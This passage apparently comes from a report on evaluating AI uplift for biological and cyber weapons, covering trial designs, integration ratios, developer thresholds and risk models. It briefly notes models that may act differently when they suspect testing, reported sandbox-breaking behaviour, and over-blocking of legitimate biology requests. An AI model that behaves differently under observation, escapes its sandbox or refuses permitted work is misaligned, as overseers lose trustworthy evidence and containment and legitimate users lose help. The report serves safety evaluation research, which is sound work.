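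An evaluator could wait until the faulty product causes a later failure before replacing it. That would show whether the participant notices the problem, but it would take longer and use more materials. If the inspection misses a fault, as the daily checks did for two people at Los Alamos, neither version will identify the right step.

### Starting at different points

In another design, evaluators randomly assign people to different starting points in a workflow, and each person continues to the end. If the workflow has three steps, some people begin at step one, some begin at step two with a good product from step one, and some do only the last step. Nobody receives another product after starting.

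Suppose 12% of people who start at step one finish, 30% of those who start at step two, and 50% of those who start at step three. Adding step one reduces the chance of finishing to 40% of what it is from step two (12% divided by 30%). Adding step two reduces it to 60% of what it is from step three (30% divided by 50%). The first step is therefore the greater obstacle. Because starting points are assigned at random, differences in ability between the people who reach each step don't bias this result.

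The 40% also reflects problems that step one causes in later steps. Suppose half the people who begin at step one pass it, but their products make the following steps harder. The difference between 50% and 40% then measures that added difficulty, along with any other burden of doing all the work in one run. A separate test of step one would show only the 50%.

The design divides the sample into more groups. Three starting points, each with and without AI, make six groups. The people who begin earliest are still likely to show a floor effect. Late starters also lack knowledge they would have gained from the earlier work, such as which batch behaved strangely. The evaluator can give them notes, but good notes may be easier to use than a novice's own memory and records.

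Starting a test partway through a workflow is much easier with AI agents, because an evaluator can save the state of a simulated network and start any number of runs from it. A laboratory has to make and store the intermediate products, some of which may not keep for long. AISI plans to compare runs that start outside its hardest cyber range with runs that start inside it.

### Measuring integration directly

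The closest coupling comes from asking a random subsample to do the whole workflow while everyone else attempts the steps separately. The evaluator can then compare the two sets of results using an integration ratio:

Integration ratio = full-run success rate ÷ success rate predicted from the separate steps

If each person in the second group attempts all the steps, the best prediction is the share who pass every one. That share already accounts for the same people tending to do well at each step, so the ratio mostly reflects the work that splitting the workflow removed. A ratio of 0.5 means half as many people finish a full run as the step results predict. The ratio can exceed 1 if people in a full run find an easier route, or if the separate tests have stricter pass marks than the next step requires.

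For example, a hypothetical trial recruits 400 novices and randomly gives half of them access to AI. In each half, 120 people attempt the steps separately and 80 attempt the full workflow, with the same total time and limits on materials.

| | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every separate step | 30 of 120 (25%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | 1.6 |
| Finished the full workflow | 8 of 80 (10%) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 2.25 |
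| Integration ratio | 0.40 | 0.56 | |

The 95% confidence interval for the integration ratio is about 0.19 to 0.83 without AI and 0.35 to 0.89 with it. Both intervals lie below 1, which is fairly good evidence that the step results overstate the absolute chance of success in both groups.

The trial gives much weaker evidence about uplift. The full-run risk ratio is 1.4 times the step ratio, which is also the integration ratio with AI divided by the integration ratio without it. This suggests that AI helps with integration and that the steps understate uplift, but the interval runs from 0.6 to 3.3, so the steps could instead overstate it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a factor of 1.4, the trial would need about 13 times as many people, or more than 5,000.

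An evaluator can get a more precise estimate by assuming that the integration ratio is the same with and without AI. The separate steps and the full runs then estimate the same risk ratio. Weighting each result by its precision gives a combined ratio of 1.7 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.4), whereas the full runs alone give an interval of 1.04 to 4.9. However, this assumes that AI neither helps nor harms integration, and whether it does is often what the evaluator wants to know. It would be safer to report both results and state the assumption behind the combined one.

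The ratio is also useful for testing later models. Suppose 60% of people using a newer model pass every separate step. Multiplying by the previous ratio of 0.56 gives an estimated full-run success rate of 34%. Uncertainty in the ratio alone gives a plausible range of about 21% to 54%, which is still below the 60% estimate based only on the step results.

This design is expensive because of the full runs. In the invented trial, they need 160 people, slightly more than the whole Active Site trial had, and a harmless workflow with connected steps. If only 2% of people finished without AI, 80 full runs would produce one or two successes, and the integration ratio would be almost impossible to estimate. The ratio can also become outdated. If a new model is no better at individual steps but much better at keeping track of a long project, more people will finish the workflow while the step scores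 stay the same, and evaluators will only discover this by doing new full runs.

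## What the results can support in a risk decision

Before releasing a model, a developer compares its test results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer plans to add stronger protections. Most thresholds describe a whole outcome, such as a novice making and using a weapon, but most of the evidence concerns separate steps, written plans or simulated attacks. The developer therefore has to infer from partial evidence whether the whole outcome is possible.

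### What the thresholds cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that could use the model to take a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 from design to dissemination, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

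No evaluator could safely test either process in full. The Active Site trial used a harmless virus and ended with its production, so it provides no evidence about obtaining a dangerous agent or deploying one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Its "Critical" threshold for cyber attacks is closer to a component of an attack than to a whole one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches that level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An evaluator can test this on real software without having the model attack an organisation. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the threshold. Constantin (2026)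 reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was already revising the framework, so these definitions may not last.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to the additional expected harm that a model enables. This harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, but a trial measures only how often they succeed.

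The thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests comparing a novel-weapons model with a world where no AI is better than the best of 2023. A trial's internet group may now get some AI help from search engines, so the measured uplift could be smaller than the uplift over the threshold's baseline.

Rewording a threshold can also change whether a model is judged to reach it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic (2026) revised it on 26 May to more closely match the threat that concerned the company. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, although without safeguards it could significantly uplift well-resourced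 threat actors. That finding would probably have put the model over the threshold under the older wording.

The new wording is defensible, because "significant help" could mean only that an expert saves a few weeks. But anyone comparing determinations over time has to check whether the model changed or the threshold did.

### How Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 started from component tests. The model scored high on most of those covering known weapons. It passed Anthropic's threshold for notable performance on both long-form virology tasks and scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. It did much worse on the design task. Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed the CB-1 threshold, and the company applied the corresponding protections.

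Mythos 5.1 also scored high on tests related to novel weapons. In one, it received measurements for some RNA sequences, predicted the values of others and designed new ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in that field. The model's prediction score was above their 90th percentile, and Anthropic concluded that it matched the top performers. In another test, the model used its own knowledge to predict which altered virus shells would assemble, and did better than a simple application of a specialised protein model.

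Anthropic nevertheless ruled out CB-2. It considers the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient", and relied on the observations of people who worked with the model. They found that the model rarely produced original ideas and tended to accept a user's framing of a problem. It sometimes misreported published findings and made plans that ignored limits on space and staff. It also failed to account for how errors compound over a long programme, a weakness in integration that tests of separate steps could easily miss.

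The conclusion is plausible, but some of these weaknesses are stronger evidence against CB-2 capability than others. The recent PhDs in Anthropic's hypothetical team would know the field well enough to catch a misreported finding. Weak ideas are a more serious limitation, because original thinking is much of what the team would otherwise need a leading specialist for.

The evidence was also limited. The results include ratings from only three chemists, who disagreed sharply. Most participants used a version of the model without safeguards. That version seemed to have some of these weaknesses more strongly than the final model, which slightly reduced Anthropic's confidence. In the main RNA test, the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, far less than a team with millions of dollars could afford, so its score may understate what such a team could achieve.

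Anthropic described no outside review of its overall conclusion on chemical and biological weapons. Such a review can change how convincing a conclusion looks. METR (2026) had access to non-public material when it examined a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, on automated research. METR's original review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

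Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the next model before its release in November. Outside tests add evidence, but they don't replace a review of how the developer reasons from all the evidence to its conclusion.

OpenAI followed its component scores more directly when it classified GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model released in October. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% on a test of hazardous knowledge, and Astra scored 63.3%. Because the two share the same weights, Astra's lower score does not mean it was less capable.

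OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct, to estimate how much capability might be missed because of safety training. This raised Rosalind's result to 85.0%, above the indicative 80% mark for High capability. With that adjustment, the model passed the marks on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the model's High classification. The adjustment is cautious because the model might have answered some of the refused questions wrongly. OpenAI warned that the tests measure specific capabilities, not the full ability to cause biological harm.

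### What a pass or a failure can show

Failure at a step rules out completing the workflow only if there is no way around the step and no outside help with it. Suppose 5% of people can do a certain step. If every route requires it and everyone works alone, at most 5% can finish. If 30% of people could buy the step's product or hire someone to make it, and 5% of the rest could make it themselves, the limit rises to 33.5%. A model's failure at a step is even weaker evidence that the workflow will fail, because the user may already know how to do that step.

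Success at every tested step doesn't show that anyone can complete the workflow, because the tests may have left out essential work. Evaluators should give the result less weight the more often a model without the full ability would also pass.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can guide someone through the whole workflow, and that a model with this ability would pass the component tests 95% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the following results.

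| Chance that a model without the ability passes | Chance that the model has the ability after a pass | Chance that it has the ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 32% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 21% | 11% |

In the middle row, a failure is quite reassuring, but a pass leaves the evaluator unsure. In the bottom row, the tests have become so easy that a pass provides almost no information. This is roughly what happened to biology benchmarks. METR explains that companies could use these benchmarks to help rule out risks while models did worse than experts, but models now outperform experts on most of them.

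A success on the full workflow shows only that the workflow can be completed under the conditions of the test, such as a cyber range without defenders or a fully stocked laboratory. It doesn't show how often attempts would succeed. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for the success rate.

A failure on the full workflow is weak evidence when there are few runs. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no success in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is therefore:

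Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no successes in 10 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 26%. It falls to 9.5% after 30 failed runs and 3% after 100. Ruling out a success rate of 1% at the same confidence level requires 299 failures in a row. That many runs is feasible for an AI agent on a simulated network, but hardly for novices who each need eight weeks in a laboratory.

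Even a result of 299 failures applies only to the prompts, tools and spending limits used in the test. A model might also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Risk models that join the steps

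Risk analysts try to connect such results to an estimate of harm. One method is an event tree, which works like Swain and Guttmann's trees for human error but starts with an attempted attack. A simple version of the final calculation is:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average damage from a success

With 20 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and $50 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 30 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million a year. Step tests may help estimate the success rate, but the analyst needs other evidence for the number of attempts and the damage.

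A Bayesian network is better suited to steps that depend on a common cause. It represents each uncertain quantity as a node, with arrows from the quantities that influence it and a table of conditional probabilities. An attacker's skill can be one node with arrows to every step. Evidence of success at one step raises the estimated skill, which raises the estimated chance of success at the others. The analyst can also enter a test result as evidence and see how much it changes the estimate for the whole attack.

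*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, divides nine kinds of cyberattack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts, and language models imitating experts, estimate what a given benchmark score implies for each quantity. A computer then draws many random values from these estimates to show the range of possible results.

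The approach makes every assumption visible, so critics can challenge a particular number instead of a general impression. But relating a benchmark score to a real attack still requires judgement. If the estimates for five steps are each 20% too high, their product is about 2.5 times what it should be. Claude Mythos Preview also has a perfect score on Cybench, one of the benchmarks, so that score can't distinguish it from a much stronger model.

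The US Department of Homeland Security completed a large assessment of bioterrorism risk in 2006, using an event tree that covered 28 biological agents. In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected serious deficiencies. One of the committee's main objections was that the model treated attackers' choices as random events with fixed probabilities, although real attackers can adapt to defences.

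Suppose attackers have two routes, with success rates of 30% and 20%, and an analyst assumes that half will take each. The estimated overall success rate is 25%. A new defence then cuts the first route's rate to 2%. If the analyst still assumes an even split, the estimate falls to 11%. But if attackers on the first route notice the defence and switch to the second, the overall rate will be 20%.

In 2010, a wider National Research Council review found that the department's methods for analysing terrorism risk were still inadequate to support its decisions. Researchers disagreed about the remedy. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) proposed a model in which the defender invests first and the attacker then chooses the most damaging option. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended event trees as one useful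 method among several.

Novices without good advice may choose a route almost at random, so fixed probabilities could describe them fairly well. But an AI system that only told them which route was better would raise their success rate in the example, before the new defence, from 25% to 30% without improving their performance at any step. A risk model that fixes the choice of route would miss this kind of uplift.

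### Which people to test

Some critics argue that novice trials test the wrong people, since Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters were not novices. Experts can also ask a model better questions and catch more of its mistakes, so they may benefit from a new capability before novices do. If developers wait for novices to succeed, they may recognize the risk too late.

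The main reply is that novices far outnumber specialists. Suppose 1,000 novices would attempt an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and five specialists would, each with a 20% chance. Each group would produce one expected success. Doubling the novices' rate with AI would add one more, while raising the specialists' rate to 30% would add half of one. But nobody knows the true numbers, and slightly different ones would reverse the comparison.

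The right group to test also depends on the threshold. The Active Site trial tested novices with some scientific education, who are close to the people described in CB-1, so it is relevant to that decision. It provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns a funded team with recent PhDs. METR has called for pilot studies of expert uplift but warns that they will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success at novel research is harder to define, and dangerous topics need more oversight.

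Experts also differ widely in skill, which makes it hard to form comparable groups. A crossover trial reduces this problem by having each person do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. If the correlation between a person's two scores is r, the number of people needed, relative to an ordinary trial with separate groups, is:

Crossover sample ÷ ordinary sample = (1 − r) / 2

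With a correlation of 0.6, 20 people could give as precise an estimate as 100 in an ordinary trial. The formula applies to measures such as quality or time, and assumes the first task doesn't affect the second. That assumption is doubtful for a long workflow, because people may learn something from AI that they later use without it.

Even a trial with the right people could understate what practised users achieve, and METR notes that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Participants may also be less motivated than a determined attacker. But trials supply equipment and materials that an attacker would have to find. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether trials over- or underestimate the real effect, so they should not be the only basis for a decision.

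### False alarms and precaution

Component tests can also raise false alarms. If a model scores well on virology questions but its users still can't produce anything, strict safeguards burden legitimate researchers without preventing much harm. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut blocked biology requests by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security reports a further fall of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

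The case for precaution is that missing a dangerous model could cost much more than restricting a harmless one. Anthropic described its decision to add protections to Claude Opus 4 as precautionary. Under a simple decision rule, a developer adds safeguards if:

P(model is dangerous) × harm prevented > cost of the safeguards

If the harm prevented is 100 times the cost of safeguards, they are worthwhile whenever the probability that the model has the full ability exceeds 1%. In the middle row of the earlier table, a model that failed the component tests still had a 2.4% chance of having the full ability, so the developer should add safeguards. If the harm is only ten times the cost, the cut-off is 10% and the same failure would justify leaving them out. Two people who agree about what a test shows can therefore reach different decisions because they disagree about the costs.

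Precaution is easier to justify for some decisions than for others. METR distinguishes when to start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably. Safeguards take months to build, so a developer that waits until it finds danger in a trial may not have them ready in time. A company that keeps control of its model can strengthen its safeguards after release, and METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it needs stronger evidence of safety beforehand.

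### What developers need to report

Readers can judge these inferences only if they know how the tests worked. Under the STREAM standard, developers should explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and scored it, how they prompted the model, and how the results led to the conclusion. They should also report the model's results and a human or other baseline.

Small differences in test setup can change a comparison between models. Infobae reports that on 30 October OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on a biology test by the research group SecureBio from 61.6% to 59.2%. Astra had used web search in the original test, while the models it was compared with had not.

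A developer that splits a workflow would also need to report all five choices about how it did so, from who supplied the inputs to what counted as completion. Raw counts matter as much as percentages, since zero successes in 10 runs and zero in 300 support very different conclusions.

Developers would help most by stating in advance which results would change their decisions. Anthropic sets marks for notable performance on individual tests, but acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Readers can therefore check whether Mythos 5.1 passed a mark, but not whether different results would have led Anthropic to declare that the model had reached CB-2. Some details of biological tests are too dangerous to publish, so only a reviewer with confidential access could fully check Anthropic's reasoning.
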